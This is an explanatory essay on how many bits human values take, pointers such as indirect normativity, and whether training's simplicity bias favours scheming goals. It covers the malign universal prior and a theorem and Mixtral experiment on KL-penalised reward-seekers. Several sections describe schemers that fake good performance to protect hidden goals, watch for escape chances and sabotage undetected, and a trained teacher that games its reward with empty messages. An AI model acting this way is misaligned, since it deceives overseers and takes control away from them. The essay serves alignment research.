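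For a language model, a description of human values consists of a question and corrections to its answers. A question of 200 characters takes about 200 bits. Suppose human values amount to a million yes-or-no judgments and the model gets 95 per cent of them right. If the errors have no pattern, the corrections take about 286,000 bits, which is much less than the million bits needed for listing every judgment but far more than the question takes. The question alone is a complete description only if one accepts the model's errors.

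### A short program that points at values

Yudkowsky limits the thesis to "non-meta" solutions, which specify the goal directly. A program can instead specify where to find the goal. *The Pointers Problem* calls the search for such an instruction the compressed pointer problem. The task is to give a system a small amount of information that makes it try to learn human values in an appropriate way.

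The simplest pointer to human values is an instruction to maximize how often people press a button to show approval. This takes few bits to specify, but it specifies button presses rather than human values. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes that an agent whose only goal is reward may hijack its own reward function, for example by pressing the button itself.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a more careful pointer. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes the proposal. Someone makes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function is whichever one this person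 finally produces.

The definition is precise even though nobody can carry out the calculation, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" is an exact number that nobody knows. The AI would have to reason about what the person would conclude, as mathematicians estimate the number of primes without counting them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* motivates such definitions. The author's utility function probably has no simple specification, but one can define the utility of a world as how good the author would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

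To Christiano's knowledge, the 2012 proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. But he does not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

A pointer like this can fail because the shortest program that predicts a person's answers may describe the whole universe instead of just the person. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) considers a deterministic universe with a short description. If its laws and starting state take 10,000 bits, about 330 more can pick out any cubic metre of the observable universe at any second of its history. The total is far less than 7.3 billion bits, so a search for the shortest program might return the universe and an address. That program would predict the person's actual answers, but it would not provide a separate model of the person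 that one could move to a quiet library for several centuries.

The search could also return a program containing agents with their own aims. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use the universal prior to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many programs in the prior contain agents with an incentive to alter such predictions to influence whoever relies on them. No one can run this idealized method, and it is unclear how far the hazard applies to practical approximations.

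Even a correct model leaves several choices open. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whose brain to use, at what age, in what environment and for how long, and whether the model should include hunger. Hunger makes people less charitable and less able to think clearly, but it may also be part of how they understand suffering. None of these choices takes many bits to specify. Picking one of 8 billion people, for example, takes only 33. But a different choice could lead to a completely different utility function, so even a very short pointer can be fragile.

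### What more thinking cannot supply

Centuries of reflection add almost no information about humanity to the starting material, because a program that processes data can add at most about as many bits as the program itself contains. If the brain model leaves out hunger, the simulated person may work out that something is missing but cannot recover what hunger is like from thought alone.

The same limit applies to an AI that thinks in isolation. If its program is 100,000 bits long and it has never received any data about people, it shares at most about 100,000 bits of information with their values, no matter how long it runs. This limit is the strongest support for the "without further looking at humans" part of the thesis.

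Yudkowsky worries that labelled examples might not determine all 1,000 bytes of a definition. If 50 bytes (400 bits) remain undetermined, 2^400 definitions fit the examples equally well. The AI can rank them by simplicity, but if values have no simple core, the simplest one is probably wrong. Thinking harder can't supply the missing bits, but the AI can get them by asking people yes-or-no questions. Each answer supplies at most 1 bit, so it must ask at least 400.

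But the limit matters only for information that the input lacks. Human writing contains a huge amount of information about what people want, and extracting it takes computation. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI that already understands human concepts might need only a short instruction telling it to rely on psychology research.

### What language models changed

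The thesis assumes no access to information about humans, but language models have been given such information. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that the success of these models should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, more optimistic. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. The essay states that human judgments have a finite complexity, but "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small". In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom obeys an order to fill a cauldron and floods the room.

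By 2023, GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett distinguishes three abilities: understanding human values, stating them in a form that others can use, and pursuing them. MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values. But according to Barnett, MIRI expected that an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would be hard to obtain, and GPT-4 was close to being such a function. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 pursues what it judges to be good.

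Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people approve of. He argued that the complexity matters later, when developers try to give the AI its preferences using unreliable methods. Getting a detailed pattern into those preferences, he said, is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. He called the central role of language models a small reason for optimism, but saw a much larger reason for pessimism in how hard deep learning systems are to understand.

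Other participants expressed the disagreement in bits. One condensed Barnett's position into code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that someone would still have to explain how the answers make a powerful AI safe. Critics of this comparison pointed out that a stranger on the phone lacks context and is too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model can be part of the AI and use the AI's information.

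Both sides are partly right, because they are discussing different quantities. K(values | a language model) is probably small for ordinary judgments, which supports Barnett's claim about stating values. That doesn't show that K(values) is small, because the model is itself a very long description that contains data from human writing. The thesis still holds as Yudkowsky states it, but it matters much less in practice because developers don't have to write the bits by hand. Barnett concludes that the argument now rules out only extremely naive approaches.

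Judging as well as an average person may not be good enough for an AI that searches for the best-rated plan. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but wrongly gets top marks from a model. Someone who asks about ten plans will almost never encounter the error, but a program that searches a billion will find about 1,000 harmful plans with top marks. If only ten good plans earn the same marks, a random choice among the top-rated plans will be harmful about 99 per cent of the time. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, and inconsistent with what Yudkowsky's essays implied. That is a fair point about the history of the argument, but the problem in the example comes from the number of plans searched, whatever the essays implied.

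Barnett also predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. Later results support the view that identifying an intended goal is not the main obstacle. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra had to work out the goal of each ARC-AGI-3 game for itself to get its perfect score, although such goals are much simpler than a person's values.

Evidence that a model pursues human values is harder to obtain than evidence that it represents them. A model could represent human values without using that representation to choose its actions, just as the maze map that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed may have played no part in choosing moves. Some participants in the 2023 discussion asked how anyone could know whether a model shares human preferences or only predicts them. Good behaviour does not answer this, since many goals can produce the same behaviour in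 familiar situations.

Yudkowsky's comparison between facts and values helps explain why a model could predict what people call good without pursuing it. Learning facts has a short core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses and update on evidence. This core let humans, who had evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, discover general relativity. What people will call good is also a fact about the world, so a model that predicts text well should learn it too, but the core doesn't require the model to pursue the outcomes it predicts people will praise.

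A model's knowledge of human values also shortens the description of goals that conflict with them. "Bring about what this model classifies as good" and "bring about what this model classifies as bad" are equally short. Without the model, either goal might take billions of bits to describe. An AI's goal therefore depends on how training selects among the goals that can be described briefly using its knowledge.

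## Which goals a bias towards short descriptions favours

Training might favour goals with short descriptions. The universal prior quantifies this bias by giving each goal the weight 2^-K, where K is the complexity of its utility function. A goal whose shortest description is 10 bits longer than another's starts out 2^10 = 1,024 times less likely.

These odds apply before any data or selection, and a little evidence can reverse them. Suppose an agent with the longer goal would always take the action that training rewards, while one with the shorter goal would take it half the time. Ten rewarded actions in a row would then cancel a 10-bit difference in length. The lengths also depend on the universal machine, and Leike and Hutter saw no solution to the problem of choosing one.

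The prior favours any short goal over any long one, but it doesn't necessarily favour short goals as a group. One 20-bit goal has the same weight as 1,024 30-bit goals combined. A class of long goals can therefore be likely if it has enough members, so arguments about simplicity often depend on how many goals each class contains.

A prior over goals is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. The usual exception to the thesis is a goal too complex for the agent to represent. For example, an agent with a trillion bits of memory cannot store an arbitrary ranking of outcomes that takes ten trillion bits. Greater capability makes this exception rarer. Greater capability can also shrink the differences in description length between goals, because human values have a much shorter description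 for an agent with a good model of people.

### Simple functions and simple goals

The best evidence that neural networks have a simplicity bias comes from experiments on small functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is a table of 128 answers, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of answers, much as gzip does in a file.

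The probability that a random network computed a given function fell roughly as 2^-K, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancelled and the networks computed simple functions about as often as complex ones. A function picked uniformly from the whole set would almost always be complex.

Mingard and colleagues then varied the strength of the bias, which is weaker in one type of network when the starting parameters are more widely spread. They trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased network on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased network generalized much better than the weakly biased one when the target was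 simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex. Even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this did not make up for the enormous number of complex functions.

The experiment measures a preference for simple functions, not simple goals. "Win at Go" is a short description of a goal, but a table of the best moves would score as almost random on a Lempel–Ziv measure, as the digits of pi do. By that measure, a crude habit such as always playing next to the opponent's last stone is much simpler than good play. The networks in the experiment had no goals, and the experiment doesn't show which of two goals a network would acquire if both led to the same answers.

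Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives another reason for caution. A preference for simple hypotheses helps a network learn facts because many real patterns are simple. But unless there are objective moral truths, no goal is the true one, so this doesn't explain why training would favour simple goals. Carlsmith is more convinced by the explanation that an algorithm with fewer parameters leaves more of the network free for other work that earns reward.

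### A simple goal behind good behaviour

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode of a game, where an episode is the period whose results affect the reward. One model's goal might be to get gold coins in each episode. Another's might be to maximize the number of paperclips over all time, and it might collect coins only because doing so protects that goal from further training until it can gain power. Carlsmith calls the second model a schemer. Both models can earn full reward, so developers can't tell them apart by reward alone.

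A model that isn't scheming needs a goal close to what the developers reward, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal could motivate a schemer. If training favours simple goals, it can therefore select the simplest from a much larger set of schemer goals. Carlsmith attributes a version of this argument to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. That version treats the length of a model's algorithm as the combined length of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between schemers and other models.

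Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save in a network with a trillion of them. If the network uses at most 1 per cent of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million. A schemer with a one-parameter goal would then save about a millionth of the network. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, since it has to know what its developers want, so it can save only on the pointer that makes one concept the goal instead of another. Even if the network had 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), a pointer would need at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters in a trillion.

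A schemer also has to do extra reasoning. It must work out that good performance serves its goal, and keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or is facing a test. If it secretly sabotages its developers' work, it must avoid detection. Carlsmith imagines a network that takes 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and spends 10 of them deciding to perform well. That is 0.1 per cent of its computation, while the saving is at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving in parameters, but calls the calculation hazy. A model might do this reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion in memory instead of deriving it every time.

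The conclusion also depends on how training weighs length against time. The table compares three possibilities, using the saving of 50 bits.

| How training weighs them | Saving from the simpler goal | Cost of 0.1 per cent more computation |
|---|---|---|
| By share of the network's resources | 50 parameters in a trillion | 0.1 per cent |
| By the prior 2^-K | 50 bits, or a factor of about 10^15 | none |
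| By Levin's Kt | 50 bits | about 0.0014 bits |

Carlsmith's comparison corresponds to the first row. In the other two rows, the simpler goal has an enormous advantage unless the extra reasoning needs its own instructions, as Carlsmith acknowledges it might. If those instructions take more than 50 bits, they cancel the saving. Mingard and colleagues' small networks behaved roughly as in the second row, but with functions instead of goals. It is not yet known which row best describes the training of a large model, and the answer matters more than the exact number of bits.

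### Can anyone count goals?

According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance. This argument doesn't take into account the lengths of the goals' descriptions. Carlsmith doubts this strict version. Bob may usually eat Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Similarly, schemers could outnumber other models by 2^100 to 1, but if each step of training can halve the set of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously but don't establish how likely it is.

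Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. They give the example of a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so nearly all the functions that fit the 992 known answers give wrong answers elsewhere, yet the network learned to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that knowing of no reason to prefer any function or goal does not justify assuming that all are equally likely.

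Weighting by description length explains the network's success. A table of answers to all the problems takes about 1.4 billion bits. If all such tables are equally likely, those that fit the 992 training answers have a total probability of about 2^-14,000. A program for addition might take 1,000 bits, which gives it a weight of 2^-1,000. The program is therefore about 2^13,000 times as likely as all the fitting tables together, despite their far greater number. Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope made this point without the numbers. They accepted that counting functions equally is a mistake, but argued that a count weighted by simplicity predicts generalization and can still favour misaligned goals.

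One commenter calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Suppose a 100-bit program plans for whatever goal the next 50 bits describe. There are 2^50 such complete programs, each with a weight of 2^-150, so their total weight is 2^-100. If just one goal is intended, it has 2^-50 of that total. The others remain possible as long as they all lead to good performance in training, which they do if the model can scheme. The same commenter concedes that counting is negligible evidence if something else rules out scheming. Another asks what counting adds once the goals have unequal weights. Part of the answer is that counting adds up the weights of goals that lead to similar behaviour, as in the example, but the result depends on those weights.

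Belrose and Pope also challenge the simplicity argument with a parody. A network could overfit by answering its training problems correctly and giving a constant answer to all others, which sounds simpler than adding correctly everywhere. This parody is weaker than the one about counting, because a program that behaves this way has to specify which problems were in the training set. That takes about 18,000 bits for 992 random problems out of 100 million. A schemer doesn't need such a list if it can infer from context whether it is in training. The inference takes computation, but a general planner may need few extra instructions for it.

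Belrose and Pope's other objections concern what networks can easily learn. They argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it can escape. They also argue that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with long chains of if-then reasoning. This second point applies less to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

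A deeper disagreement is about what a goal is. Belrose and Pope, like Dennett, treat a goal as a compact way to describe behaviour, which training shapes directly. They therefore reject the idea that training selects a goal from many candidates and installs it in the system. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. But a compact description can still matter if it predicts what a system will do in new situations, and two goals that fit the training equally well may predict different behaviour.

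*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states that counting arguments work only if there is no good reason to expect training to select the rarer kind of goal. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* agrees with a proponent of the deception argument that the biases of training determine which of several identically behaving models it produces, and that researchers understand these biases poorly.

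A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a study by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to play a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still went right. Putting the coin in random places in about 2 per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. "Go right" has a shorter description than "find the coin", so the failure fits a simplicity bias, and the fix shows that a little data can overcome that bias. In the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, a language model picked up useless keys, which may likewise reflect a habit learned from games.

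Both agents acquired habits connected with their training. Under a strong simplicity bias that ignored this connection, a model trained to collect coins might instead acquire the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that were the long-term goal with the shortest description. Carlsmith doubts such predictions. He also objects that if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model gains little from scheming to protect its present goal, because training will change that goal anyway. Neither of the two agents was a capable schemer, however, so the experiments are better evidence about simple habits than about hidden long-term goals.

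### Agents inside the universal prior

The universal prior raises a related problem without any training. Christiano argues that some of its short programs contain worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could deliberately influence the predictions of anyone who uses it. The argument has four steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. The program contains only the laws and the starting state, and life develops from them.
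2. Some civilizations in these universes realize that a universal prior would include their world. They also care about other universes where someone uses this prior for important decisions.
3. They work out what data such a decision-maker would have, and try to make their own universe's program print the same data.
4. The program predicts correctly for a long time and so keeps its weight. At an important moment, the civilization makes it print a false prediction that serves its own aims.

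An honest program for the same data has to specify the decision-maker's universe and the sensor's place in it. The civilization's program could be shorter, even though it contains a second universe. This is because the civilization looks for its targets only among important decision-makers, while the honest program has to distinguish the sensor from every other place, including the insides of stars. The table illustrates this with made-up lengths, except for the 330-bit address in space and time from the earlier example and the 7 bits for a choice that the civilization makes with a probability of 1 per cent.

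| Part of the description | Honest program | Program with a civilization |
|---|---|---|
| The civilization's universe | none | 150 bits |
| Rule for reading its output | none | 50 bits |
| Chance that the civilization tries this | none | 7 bits |
| The decision-maker's universe | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Which sensor to predict | 330 bits | 60 bits |
| Total | 1,330 bits | 1,267 bits |

With these numbers, the civilization's program is 63 bits shorter than the honest one and has about 10^19 times its weight. If describing the civilization's universe took 300 bits instead of 150, the honest program would be 87 bits shorter and would outweigh the other by an even larger factor. Small changes in unknown lengths can therefore reverse the conclusion.

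An exchange under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* concerns the rule for reading the output. The inhabitants cannot observe which events in their universe cause the program to print a bit. A critic of Christiano's argument describes a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which can print 0, print 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 possible sets of instructions, so guessing the right one takes about 127 bits. Intelligence can't reduce this number, because nothing in the inhabitants' world depends on which set is correct.

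Christiano replies that an honest program needs an equally special rule to read an ordinary camera. If physics were the Game of Life, reading data off a moving hard drive would take a lot of extra machinery. A civilization that understood its physics could send its message through something easier to read, such as star-sized clumps of matter or extremely energetic events, and could use many such channels at once. It could do this without knowing which channel is right, as long as its chance of success is higher than the chance that a random rule reads a particular camera. This answers the claim that guessing is hopeless, but it doesn't show that the civilization's total is shorter.

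Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gives serious weight to a simulation hypothesis, the prior's users should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth accepts that the prior leaves out people's knowledge that any predictor of their universe is a physical thing within it, usually one that intelligent beings built. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this, so specifying it takes extra bits. A hypothesis about a civilization that seeks out decision-makers already implies much of this information, so it needs fewer of those bits.

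Wyeth still thinks the argument probably fails in practice because it depends on so many conditions. The civilization's universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and provide an enormous amount of computation. Its inhabitants must care about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want different predictions. The decision-maker's universe also has to be computable, and the decision-maker must be able to reason about the civilization. Each important moment that passes without interference also reduces the weight of hypotheses that predicted interference then, although this may happen slowly.

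The error bound for Solomonoff induction limits the damage but does not prevent it. If an honest program of 1,330 bits produces deterministic data, the induction makes at most 1,330 errors on that data, but a civilization could save its few false predictions for the moments when they matter most. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one participant proposes considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. The same kind of bound then holds relative to any efficient predictor within these limits. Another participant objects that the limits would exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the best remaining program might be an efficient predictor with goals of its own.

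According to an objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a time limit also requires the civilization to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computation than the predictor does. The reply there is that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so such a gap is common. Neither side shows that such a gap exists in this case.

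Carlsmith doubts that arguments about unlimited searches over programs deserve much weight in predicting what training produces, and Belrose and Pope reject the comparison with neural networks altogether. The evidence from small networks doesn't show that the comparison holds, because a bias towards regular tables of 128 answers is very different from a search through programs that simulate universes.

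### A reward-seeker kept close to an imitator

Developers commonly train a language model to imitate human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Because the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, they often penalize the model for departing too far from the original imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard can fail when the imitator is a Solomonoff predictor, which uses the universal prior, even if the humans it imitates would never behave badly. Their proof does not assume a hidden civilization.

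The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the imitator. It is infinite if the new policy might take an action that has zero probability under the imitator, and 20 bits if the new policy always takes an action that has a probability of 2^-20 under the imitator.

A policy that stays close to the imitator can still be far from the humans. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent because it has too little data to rule it out. The imitator still predicts people very well, losing only about 0.015 bits per decision. A new policy that also takes the action 1 per cent of the time incurs no penalty relative to the imitator, but its divergence from the humans is infinite.

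The theorem shows how a reward-seeker can exploit this uncertainty. Choose an event E that has never happened before, and a utility function U, such as the sum of all future rewards. For every program in the imitator's mixture, there is a modified program that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues U. The modification takes about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(threshold) + constant

extra bits. The constant covers a search through possible policies, and the threshold tells the search when it has found a good enough one.

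Since E has never happened, each modified program has made the same predictions as the original. The human data therefore fit both equally well, and the modified program keeps at least 2^-Δ of the original's weight. When E happens, the imitator gives at least about 2^-Δ of its probability to near-optimal pursuit of U. A reward-seeker can adopt this behaviour for a total penalty of about Δ bits.

Suppose U takes 50 bits, E takes 30, the threshold takes 70 and the constant is 100. The penalty is then at most about 250 bits, however long the agent acts. Over a million actions, this averages 0.00025 bits per action. The imitator alone would almost never behave this way, since 2^-250 is a tiny probability, but the reward-seeker selects this behaviour.

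The threshold in the bound is the value the search aims for multiplied by the probability that the imitator's mixture gave to the whole history, which can be extremely small. But the threshold need not be exact. If the history has a probability of about 2^-1,000,000,000, the size of the exponent takes about 61 bits to write in the simple code used earlier for numbers. Another 7 bits or so specify the threshold to within 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues note that using a simpler threshold may require accepting a somewhat lower value.

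More human data hardly help. They rule out some modified programs by making more events familiar, but new simple events keep occurring, such as the number of actions first reaching 2^40, which a very short program can recognize. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. A safe limit on the penalty can therefore grow only extremely slowly as the data increase.

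The theorem shows that the penalty still permits near-optimal behaviour, not that every reward-seeker will do harm. The danger depends on whether near-optimal behaviour is bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that can earn the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of its reward and preventing people from interfering, and that is capable enough to find such a strategy.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning to play a teacher, and the original model played a student. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive another model rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The teacher's total divergence from the original model was capped at either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

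The teacher learned to send empty messages. These often led to empty replies, each of which counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a conversation had room for many of them. Most of the penalty came at the beginning, when the teacher had to establish the unusual pattern. After that, the original model also predicted empty messages, so continuing added very little to the penalty. With 20 nats, the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

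GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations with the original teacher and the trained ones. The table shows how often it preferred the original.

| Trained teacher's budget | Original judged better | Original judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |

Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget did not make silence less frequent, and with the larger budget silence became more frequent, even though the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

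A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce roughly once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer with repeated silence even that often. This suggests that the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from the imitator, but it is a judgment, since they didn't have the distribution of human conversations to measure. They also did only a few training runs and discarded one that had not learned to earn much reward.

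The results support the claim that a reward-seeker can use a small budget to switch an imitator into a simple pattern, but they don't test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple because it is optimal. Silence has a short description whether or not it is optimal, and the theorem's planner would need to be far more capable than Mixtral was. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps the most plausible hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0, 20 and 30 per cent, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. If the true description of the humans is among the hypotheses kept, a requirement to stay close to this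 imitator is at least as strict as a requirement to stay close to the humans. The chance that the true description is kept can be made as high as desired.

With this protection, the agent may have no permitted action when it most needs one, and the limit to roughly human behaviour also restricts what a more capable system could achieve. In an earlier theorem, the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum, so requests become rare over time, but the total can still be large. If the probability at step t were 1 divided by the square root of t, the sum of the cubes would be only about 2.6, but the agent would ask for help about 2,000 times in its first million steps. The method also requires more computation than any real system has, and Cohen and colleagues don't yet know how to approximate it safely.
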